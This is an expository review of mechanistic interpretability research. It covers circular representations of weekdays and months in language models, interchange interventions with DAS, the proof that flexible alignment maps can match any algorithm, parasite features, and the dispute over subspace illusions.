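Language models also arrange some concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekdays and months in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is".

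Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the activations at the word "Monday", moved the point on the circle to another day's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one for the other day. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

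The intervention shows that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day, but not how it adds two days. Any method of addition would give a different answer if the starting day changed.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) compares two algorithms that Llama-3.1-8B could use to answer such questions. To find the month six months after August, the model could turn August's point halfway around the circle of months, which leads to February. It could also treat August as the number 8, add 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but only the second computes 14 as an intermediate step.

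The model's mistakes suggest that it computes the sum rather than moving around a circle, where going past December should be no harder than any other step. With offsets of up to 24 months, it answered correctly every time the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger.

The researchers used DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the question: the starting concept, the offset and the answer. They did the same for hours of the day and for ordinary sums such as "6+8=". They trained DAS on 3,584 pairs of correctly answered prompts per task and tested it on 512 others. The table gives the IIA for the two input variables just before the MLP in layer 18 and for the answer just after it.

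| Task | Starting concept or first number | Offset or second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, so the MLP seems to combine the inputs. These scores show where the inputs are combined but not which algorithm the network uses, because both algorithms have a starting concept, an offset and an answer, and so predict the same results for these swaps.

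To tell the algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks. When they inserted the layer 18 result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months it did so about as often as it answers ordinary questions correctly.

The opposite swap, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made the model output 14 (6 + 8, since August is the eighth month) or 114. Across all the months questions, the model output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 over 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after the swap they led to different numbers. If the model had only rotated a point around a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 would be the same point.

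The swap also helps explain the model's mistakes. On 63% of the month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the swap still gave the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In these cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. The researchers did not analyse how it does this conversion.

### The circles that do the adding

Llama does use circles to add, but their periods don't match those of the calendar or clock. The researchers trained probes on ordinary addition and found the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes also worked on problems about months, weekdays and hours. On the circle with period 10, 14 is at the same point as 24, while on a circle of months it would be at the same point as 2. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, which may be why the model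 sometimes outputs 114.

The answer months form a circle at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has combined the inputs. The circle therefore seems to hold the question's starting month and later the answer, but not to carry out the addition.

In the layer 18 MLP, the researchers found 28 neurons (0.2% of the total) whose output lies largely in the subspace that DAS had found for the sum. They form one group for each period. Removing all 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

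Some results support addition less clearly. To change the answer by moving the sum on these circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and even then this largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The weekday numbering also differed between experiments. Monday had to count as 5 in the swaps with addition, but moving the sum worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings to fit the results and say that they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. The case for addition is therefore strongest for months and hours, and it covers only one model.

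### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

If a model did weekday arithmetic by rotating around a circle, we might expect the points between two days to mean something, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted Monday's point towards Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing the point along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. When the researchers moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven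 separate states that happen to form a circle.

### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

So far, researchers have had to describe an algorithm before they could ask whether two networks run it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare networks without first describing the algorithm. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations, so both explain the same networks.

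Nobody can list all the implementations, so the Congruity method samples them. It makes a variant of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then it checks whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time.

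Each round makes one comparison for each network. If s is the number of times the variant was closer (or tied) in n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in 100 of them and 0.1 if it is closer in 190.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers they had built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

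They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, another family of language models, on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

Middling scores are harder to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, the score over all tokens was 0.48. That is higher than the average score among four ways of sorting a list, even though the two GPT-2 tasks are quite different. Closing brackets and punctuation at the end of a sentence scored even higher. Sun and Toneva take this as a sign that predicting these tokens depends mainly on grammar.

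The method also requires researchers to find each network's circuit, the components that matter for the task, even if they don't have to explain it. Because the method compares activations, its result may depend on which activations researchers choose. The clock and pizza networks would be a good test, since the inputs to their neurons form the same disc but their output scores follow different patterns.

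## Untrained networks that pass the test

An IIA score depends on the alignment map as well as on the network. Most of the scores in earlier sections came from rotations or swaps of whole neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some invertible map matches the two. If any such map is allowed, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses. They also trained flexible maps that scored well on untrained networks with random weights.

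### What the theorem assumes

A match in the theorem means that the network gives the algorithm's answer after every interchange intervention, including several at once. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images, but not for inputs that can be any real number.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
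3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Sutter and colleagues proved that these networks keep all the information about their inputs, even though a ReLU can give two different inputs the same output. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained nested-equality network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

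### A map that contains the algorithm

A small invented network illustrates the proof. It solves nested equality for inputs of 0 or 1, and its hidden layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if the answer is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The second holds the input read as a binary number, from 0 for (0,0,0,0) to 15 for (1,1,1,1). The output depends only on the first neuron, so nothing after this layer uses B1, the result of the first comparison.

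We can still build an alignment map that finds B1 here. For input number n, the map turns the hidden state into the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate stands for B1 and the second is spare. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first one determines B1.

A swap between two different inputs now creates a pair of coordinates that no input produces, such as (8, 0). The map must turn this pair back into a hidden state, and we can choose which one. We choose a state whose first neuron already holds the algorithm's answer and whose second neuron holds a number we haven't used yet.

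| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state we assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0), number 0 | (1,0,0,0), number 8 | (8, 0) | false | (0, 16) |
| (1,1,1,0), number 14 | (1,0,0,0), number 8 | (8, 14) | true | (1, 17) |
| (1,0,0,0), number 8 | (0,0,0,0), number 0 | (0, 8) | true | (1, 18) |

There are 240 pairs of different inputs, and each pair gets its own state, so the IIA is 100%. The same method would work for any other internal variable. But we had to run the algorithm ourselves to fill in the fourth column. The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only identifies the inputs and reads out the result.

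The full proof builds such a map for each layer in turn. Activations vary continuously, so any state that clearly gives some answer has uncountably many states near it that give the same answer. There are only countably many possible swaps, so the proof never runs out of unused states.

### Nested equality with three kinds of map

The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues returned to nested equality with a network of three layers and 16 neurons per layer. They compared three kinds of map, including the identity map and a linear map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so it can only swap groups of neurons. The linear map is the rotation (or reflection) used in the original DAS experiments.

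The nonlinear map was a RevNet, a neural network that can be run backwards. Each layer splits a vector into halves a and b, replaces a with a + F(b), and then uses the new a to replace b with b + G(a), where F and G are small networks. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order recovers the original vector, however complicated F and G are.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores for the algorithm that computes both comparisons and the one that computes only the first fell substantially by the third layer, as they had in 2023. With a ten-layer RevNet, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer.

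The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights, so a high score from such a map is poor evidence about what the trained network does. This means the RevNet's scores are poor evidence that the later layers still hold both comparisons in a form that a rotation can't separate.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The second task was indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The reference algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name appears again. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

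Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with random weights, all four matched the algorithm perfectly under a RevNet map at the middle layer. After training, the two smaller models still aligned with the algorithm, though less closely. This may be because small models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for a map to extract.

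The theorem's last assumption, which a model that can't do the task seems to violate, matters mainly for runs without a swap, where the map has no influence on the answer. A swap between two different inputs creates a new combination of coordinates, and the map can send that combination to any state that gives the right answer. A random model can therefore fail on ordinary inputs but succeed after nearly every swap. Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy would reveal this, but the comparison doesn't help when the network solves the task.

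The researchers also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every step, starting from random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model, rising roughly with the model's own accuracy |

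### Why simpler maps suffice after training

A network with random weights scrambles its input without sorting it, so the map alone has to extract the variable. A trained network already does part of this. Sutter and colleagues measured how close together a network trained on nested equality places different inputs. The table shows the smallest distances they found in large samples, averaged over ten runs.

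| Place | Same comparison results | Different comparison results | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 0.089 |

In the input, the closest pair with different comparison results is about twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same results. This ratio rises to 19 in layer 1 and 45 in layer 3. The network has moved inputs that the algorithm treats alike closer together, so less of this grouping is left to the map.

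The last column may also explain why linear maps do badly in layer 3. States with different answers are far apart there, while states with the same answer can be much closer even if their comparison results differ. The comparison results may be encoded only in small differences between states, which a rotation, unlike a RevNet, cannot enlarge.

The third algorithm, which just stores the first object, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The likely cause is the RevNet's limited size, rather than an exception to the theorem. Even on the 1.28 million swaps used for training, the map's IIA did not exceed 55%. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, few enough for the RevNet to memorise, IIA on those swaps exceeded 99%.

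The first object may be so hard to recover because inputs with different first objects but the same comparison results can lie extremely close together, and the map would have to separate them. So a low score from a flexible map doesn't show that information is missing, since it may only be hard to extract.

### Simple maps miss variables and flexible maps invent them

Sutter and colleagues also tried maps on networks they had trained to use a particular algorithm. The task was to compute (p and q) or (q and r), which is equivalent to q and (p or r), where p, q and r are each the result of comparing two objects. They used the swap-training method from the first section to train one network to store the two "and" results of the first formula, and another to store the separate values of q and (p or r).

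Linear maps distinguished the two networks. In the layer where the researchers had trained the variables, the right algorithm scored about 100% on each network, while the wrong one scored about 75% on the first and 65% on the second. With RevNets, the wrong algorithm scored almost as high as the right one and also passed.

This is a good argument for linear maps, but some networks store variables in ways that a linear map can't separate. Csordás and colleagues found that in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the position. The network adds the vectors for several positions together, so the same line can hold the values of two symbols. A search restricted to rotations would miss these variables.

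If researchers allow only simple maps, they may overlook variables that the network uses, but a more flexible map may itself compute the variables they credit to the network. Geiger and colleagues wrote in their paper on computational explanation that they knew of no pretrained language model that stores a variable nonlinearly. This gives some support for using linear maps, but researchers who search mostly with linear maps would be unlikely to find such a model.

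Linear maps can also learn part of the task. In some of the language-model experiments, their IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy. The next section covers a false match with a linear map.

A similar dispute over probes took place a few years earlier. A complex probe can read more properties from a network's activations than a simple one, but the probe may have learned to compute those properties itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels as a control. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Others measured how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity. None of these proposals settled which probe is the right one.

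The random networks show that the problem behind that dispute returns when researchers train the map that defines an intervention. Interventions had seemed to avoid it because they test what the network uses. Sutter and colleagues found it suggestive that the linear scores followed the language model's accuracy, but say they cannot formally justify treating this as support for linear maps. They advise choosing the map case by case, based on what there is reason to believe about how the network stores information.

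### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since at least the 1980s. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program requires only some mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program. These are known as triviality arguments.

Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds. If we map the first and third physical states to A and the second and fourth to B, the rock has "run" the program. The mapping correctly describes what happened, but we made it up afterwards.

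David Chalmers answered that a mapping needs more structure. In his account, a program's state has several components, and each must correspond to a suitable part of the physical system. The causal relations between those parts must match the program's rules, including the rules for states that never occur. If component 1 had been different, component 2 would have had to change according to those rules. The mapping for the rock doesn't show that this would happen, because it covers only the one sequence of states that occurred.

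Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The maps in the proof meet the requirement about what would have happened, since changing each variable separately gives the algorithm's result. But their "parts" are coordinates that may depend on every neuron in a layer in an arbitrarily complicated way, and someone who follows Chalmers could reject them as unsuitable. If only neurons count as parts, however, a network that mixes several variables in the same neurons wouldn't count as running its algorithm either. The answer therefore depends on a principled account of which parts are suitable, and that is again the question of which maps to allow.

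### Does the map work on new inputs?

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that it will work on inputs its builder has never seen. The lookup table in the invented network, for example, has no entry for a seventeenth input. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and they tested how well their trained maps generalise.

The main language-model experiment used new test sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the training data. With separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps no longer matched the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, which had learned the task, the RevNet still gave a perfect score and the linear map a fairly high one.

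Held-out data isn't always enough. The nested-equality inputs were vectors of random numbers, so the test inputs were new, but the RevNet still reached over 80% on a random network, probably because it had learned to compare vectors in general. A useful test needs inputs that differ from the map's training data in a way the network can handle but the map has had no chance to learn. Training the same kind of map on a random copy of the network also gives a baseline, much as training probes on arbitrary labels does.

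Geiger and colleagues appeal to generalisation in their reply to the triviality argument. They describe a circuit for nested equality that fails an ordinary swap test, because one component stores B1 without affecting the output and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs.

The circuit passes the test after a small change of coordinates. The first coordinate is still B1, and the second represents whether the two components agree. The second coordinate equals B2, because the answer is "true" exactly when B1 and B2 match. If B1 changes while the second coordinate stays fixed, the component that holds the answer has to flip, as it would in the algorithm. The swap succeeds only because changing B1 in the new coordinates also changes the component that the output depends on.

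For a single, precisely specified behaviour, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit does run the algorithm. They see control as a main purpose of causal explanation, and the new coordinates make it possible to control the circuit through B1 and B2, one at a time. On this view the theorem is welcome, because it guarantees that these controls exist in any suitable network.

But we usually want an explanation to predict behaviour we haven't observed. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we think she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows. But if she worked out each answer in some other way, and we found the comparisons only through a contrived translation, we have no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues conclude that explanations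 meant to predict new cases need stricter limits on the map, and that these limits may differ between kinds of system.

They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would behave on altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version could give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. These results are a practical reason to prefer linear maps, but they don't prove that networks store everything linearly.

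### Several explanations under the same rules

Limiting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) fixed the rules in advance and searched exhaustively for explanations that satisfied them. This was possible because they used very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

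Several sequences of logic gates compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers "true" if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. If a network runs one of these sequences, we might expect the others to fail the test.

The researchers first chose an algorithm and then looked for its variables in each of the 63 non-empty subsets of the six hidden neurons. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each reached 100% IIA in several places.

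The researchers also worked in the opposite order. They listed every circuit in the network that could compute XOR on its own, then looked for logic gates whose values matched the circuit's activations at every step. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. So the rules did not narrow the results to one algorithm or one location, whichever the researchers looked for first.

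Some of these alternatives may be compatible. If the first hidden layer computes a variable and the second passes it on, both locations are right. An active neuron could also mean that "only x1 is true" holds or that "if x1 then x2" fails, which are equivalent. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps conflict more seriously. The networks were tiny, so we don't know how often such conflicts occur in large ones, where nobody could list all the candidates.

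Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Scientists often accept several explanations of one thing because they answer different questions or use different levels of detail. That reason doesn't apply here, because the experiment fixed both the question and the type of explanation. One could still accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. Otherwise, one needs stricter criteria or several tests that an explanation must pass.

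### When the inputs never vary separately

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a failure that needs no complicated map. In its example, a model has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1. One determines the output and the other has no effect. A simpler model with a single input gives the same outputs.

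The single input should represent the input that affects the output. But the match also passes the test if the single input represents the irrelevant one, because the test changes only the steps between input and output, never one input without the other. The resulting explanation is then wrong about which input causes the output, and it would predict the wrong answer if the inputs were ever 0 and 1.

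A commenter suggested adding the condition that the inputs stay equal to the explanation, since explanations that hold only for typical inputs can still be useful. The post's author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. This seems right, since the explanation would still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Changing one input alone would show this in the puzzle, but in a language model many features occur together, and it is much harder to know which ones to separate.

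In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a general account of such cases, comparing them to two iron filings of which only one is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, a set of experiments on a network can only narrow the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a group of explanations that would all produce the same results in those experiments. For interchange interventions with unrestricted maps, Sutter's theorem implies that this class contains every algorithm for the task that fits into the network.

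They want researchers to state which quantity they measure, which interventions they allow and which explanations remain possible afterwards. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could interpret about half of the claims more strongly than the evidence supported. Typically, researchers find that a patching experiment changes a behaviour and then describe "the" circuit, although other circuits might have the same effect. The count depends on how readers interpret common verbs such as "encodes", so it is only a rough measure of overclaiming.

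Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found a similar gap in the ten papers they examined. None had a section on the assumptions needed for its causal conclusions to follow from its tests. They propose that authors list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

A more pragmatic view is that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it helps with a well-chosen practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They accept that different uses need different amounts of detail. Knowing which group of coordinates holds a concept may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, even if the group mixes several related concepts, but editing a single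 piece of knowledge requires separating the individual coordinates.

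## A carry digit that can be controlled but is not used

Linear maps can produce false matches, although they seem safer than arbitrary nonlinear maps, which can match any algorithm to a network that solves the task. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a false match with a linear map in Llama-3.1-8B when they looked for the carry in two-digit addition.

To add 27 and 64 on paper, we add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens column, which gives 91. In the reference algorithm, the carry is an internal variable that is either 1 or 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but set the carry to 0, its value for 18 + 11, the tens add up to 8 instead of 9 and the answer becomes 81.

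*MIB* (2025), the benchmark that proposed this variable, warned that the models might not contain it. With the rotations that DAS normally learns, swaps in Llama-3.1-8B scored 54%, and 65% at best. Sutter and colleagues tried a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the whole activation and then stretch or skew two of the rotated coordinates. They trained such a map on 34,400 pairs of problems, always at the last token of the prompt, and swapped one of the two coordinates. In layer 20, the swaps gave the algorithm's answer on at least 96.6% of new problems.

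By the usual standard, this coordinate represents the carry. To test whether the model needs it, the researchers removed both dimensions from the layer 20 activations. The model then got 98.8% of ordinary addition problems right, compared with 99.1% when intact and an average of 99.12% with two random dimensions removed. A model that never carried would get only about 55% right, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry.

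### Reading along one direction and writing along another

With any linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base's activation to

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ · w,

where r and w are vectors that depend on the map and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The swap reads how far apart the two inputs are along r, then moves the base by that amount along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector, so the swap moves the base along the line that it reads. In other linear maps they can differ, as long as ⟨r, w⟩ = 1.

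We can draw this as a plane with invented numbers. Problems with a carry cluster at 0.5 on the horizontal axis, and problems without one cluster at −0.5, all at height 0. Moving a problem sideways doesn't change its answer, but moving it above height 1 raises the answer by ten, and moving it below −1 lowers the answer by ten. Sutter and colleagues call the horizontal axis a discriminative direction, because it separates the inputs, and the vertical axis a steering direction, because it changes the output. A parasite feature is a false variable that a map creates by joining two such directions when the model does not connect them.

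In this example, the base problem, 27 + 64, is at (0.5, 0), and 18 + 11 is at (−0.5, 0). The map reads along r = (1, 0) and writes along w = (1, 2). The two problems differ by −1 horizontally, so the swap moves the base to (−0.5, −2), and the answer drops from 91 to 81. A rotation does best when it reads and writes along the diagonal, but that moves the base only to (0, −0.5), and the answer stays at 91.

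For this pair, swapping both coordinates, and so the whole plane, would move the base to the source's position, (−0.5, 0), and would not change the answer. Yet swapping one skewed coordinate within the plane has exactly the predicted effect.

The results in Llama look similar. The researchers moved randomly chosen problems to points across the plane their map had found and recorded how the answers changed. The problems' natural positions formed two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where answers stayed the same. Along the other diagonal, answers were ten higher on one side and ten lower on the other. Because the problems were chosen at random, the "ten higher" region presumably raised answers by ten even for problems that already had a carry, as if the carry were 2, which is impossible for a real carry here.

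The researchers also trained maps to change the answer by amounts other than ten. With an amount of 3, for example, giving 27 + 64 the "carry" from 18 + 11 should produce 88 instead of 91. The maps worked for every amount from 1 to 9, again on at least 96.6% of new problems. No sensible method of addition adds 3 when the final digits sum to more than 9. Success with ten is therefore weak evidence about how Llama adds, just as a probe's success means little if the probe learns arbitrary labels equally well.

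### Conditions for a false match

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- **Steering:** along some direction, activations above a threshold S produce one output and activations below −S produce the other.
- **Discrimination:** along some direction, all inputs with the property lie above a threshold D and all others lie below −D.
- **Separation:** the two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (M + S) / 2D.

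M is the largest distance of any input from zero along the steering direction. The gap is the smallest distance between any input and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same kind along the discriminative direction.

If S = 1, M = 3 and D = 2, the right-hand side is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so the gap must exceed the spread. To see why, let k be the distance a swap moves the base along the steering direction per unit of difference it reads. Inputs of different kinds are more than 4 units apart, so a swap between them moves the base by more than 4k. At worst the base starts at 3 on the wrong side and must pass 1 on the other, a distance of 4, so k = 1 is enough. A swap between inputs of the same kind moves the base by at most k times the spread, and that movement must be less than the gap to keep the output the same. With a gap of 0.8 and a spread of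 0.5, any k from 1 up to 1.6 works.

The conditions do not require the model to connect the two directions. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but the proof for them has stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads. With the same S and M, D would have to exceed 4.

### Making a subject's gender control the verb

As a control, the researchers tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

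They begin with a thought experiment, adding a neuron to a language model that handles verbs correctly. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number, and swapping the resulting coordinate makes the subject's gender change the verb.

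Real models need no extra neuron. In Pythia-1b, swaps with the enlarged maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, most strongly in layer 4. Male and female subjects formed separate clusters in the same output region, and the steering direction was at right angles to the line between them. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this test. The rule predicts a plural verb after a swap between two feminine subjects, but the model still assigns a higher probability to a singular one. For such pairs, the researchers counted an unchanged result as a success.

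Rotations had weaker effects in Pythia-1b, but they are not always safer. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 13, and the best enlarged map multiplied them by about 12. In Qwen2-1.5b, the factors were about 8 for the rotation and 17 for the enlarged map.

In genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b, by contrast, singular subjects such as "the key" were already in the region where the model predicts singular verbs, and plural subjects such as "the keys" were in the region where it predicts plural ones. A single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. This suggests checking where natural inputs lie before trusting a swap. But the researchers show only one genuine case, and they say the two directions of a parasite feature needn't be at right angles, so the check may miss some parasite features.

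Testing on new words doesn't expose a parasite feature either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained a map to make the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control its sentiment. For example, a swap between a review of a breakfast and one of a concert was meant to shift the model's preference between the labels "positive" and "negative", although both reviews were favourable. On average, these swaps made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other, even though none of the test nouns or adjectives had appeared in training. The map works for new words because the topic and sentiment directions it joins already do.

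### The dispute over subspace illusions

A similar problem had been under discussion since 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2·h2 + h3.

Only h3 carries the signal. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always 0, though changing it would change the output. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. But swapping along the diagonal between h1 and h2 turns the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This has the same effect as swapping h3, even though h3 stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

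They found something similar in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, when looking for the variable that records whether the first or the second name is repeated. DAS learned one direction for this variable in the residual stream and another in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the swap's intended effect.

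| Place | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP's last set of weights turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the null space of the weights. When the researchers removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in the null space, most of the direction's effect disappeared. They did something similar in the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that three important attention heads can't read, and most of the effect remained. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones.

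Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that using a null space is not in itself a fault. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect a real variable to lie only in directions that later weights use. They apply the removal test to h3 in the three-unit network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part in the null space leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the only unit that carries the signal.

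That result depends on the vector's length. If we scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the swap gives 5 and h3 passes. Wu and colleagues write that scaling would strengthen their objection, but by this arithmetic scaling weakens it. But the misleading diagonal also passes after scaling, because both leave the same direction, and a swap along it replaces the whole output. So the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this tiny network, and the general point about null spaces still holds.

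Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP swap changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they would count as finding nothing. But a large fall in preference need not change any answer. For instance, if the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size still matters, since three such components together could change the answer. Makelov and colleagues' other experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer.

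The false carry doesn't have these weaknesses. Swapping it changed the answers as predicted on nearly all new problems, and its discriminative direction need not lie in a null space, so the model may use that direction for something else. Sutter and colleagues regard subspace illusions as a special case of parasite features. Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a position passes through it, but the false carry was there.

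### Activations that no input produces

In the invented plane, the swap put 27 + 64 at (−0.5, −2), far from any natural problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps often do this. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Only boxes whose sides line up with the coordinate axes avoid this. The paper reports such divergence in language models with DAS and two other common methods.

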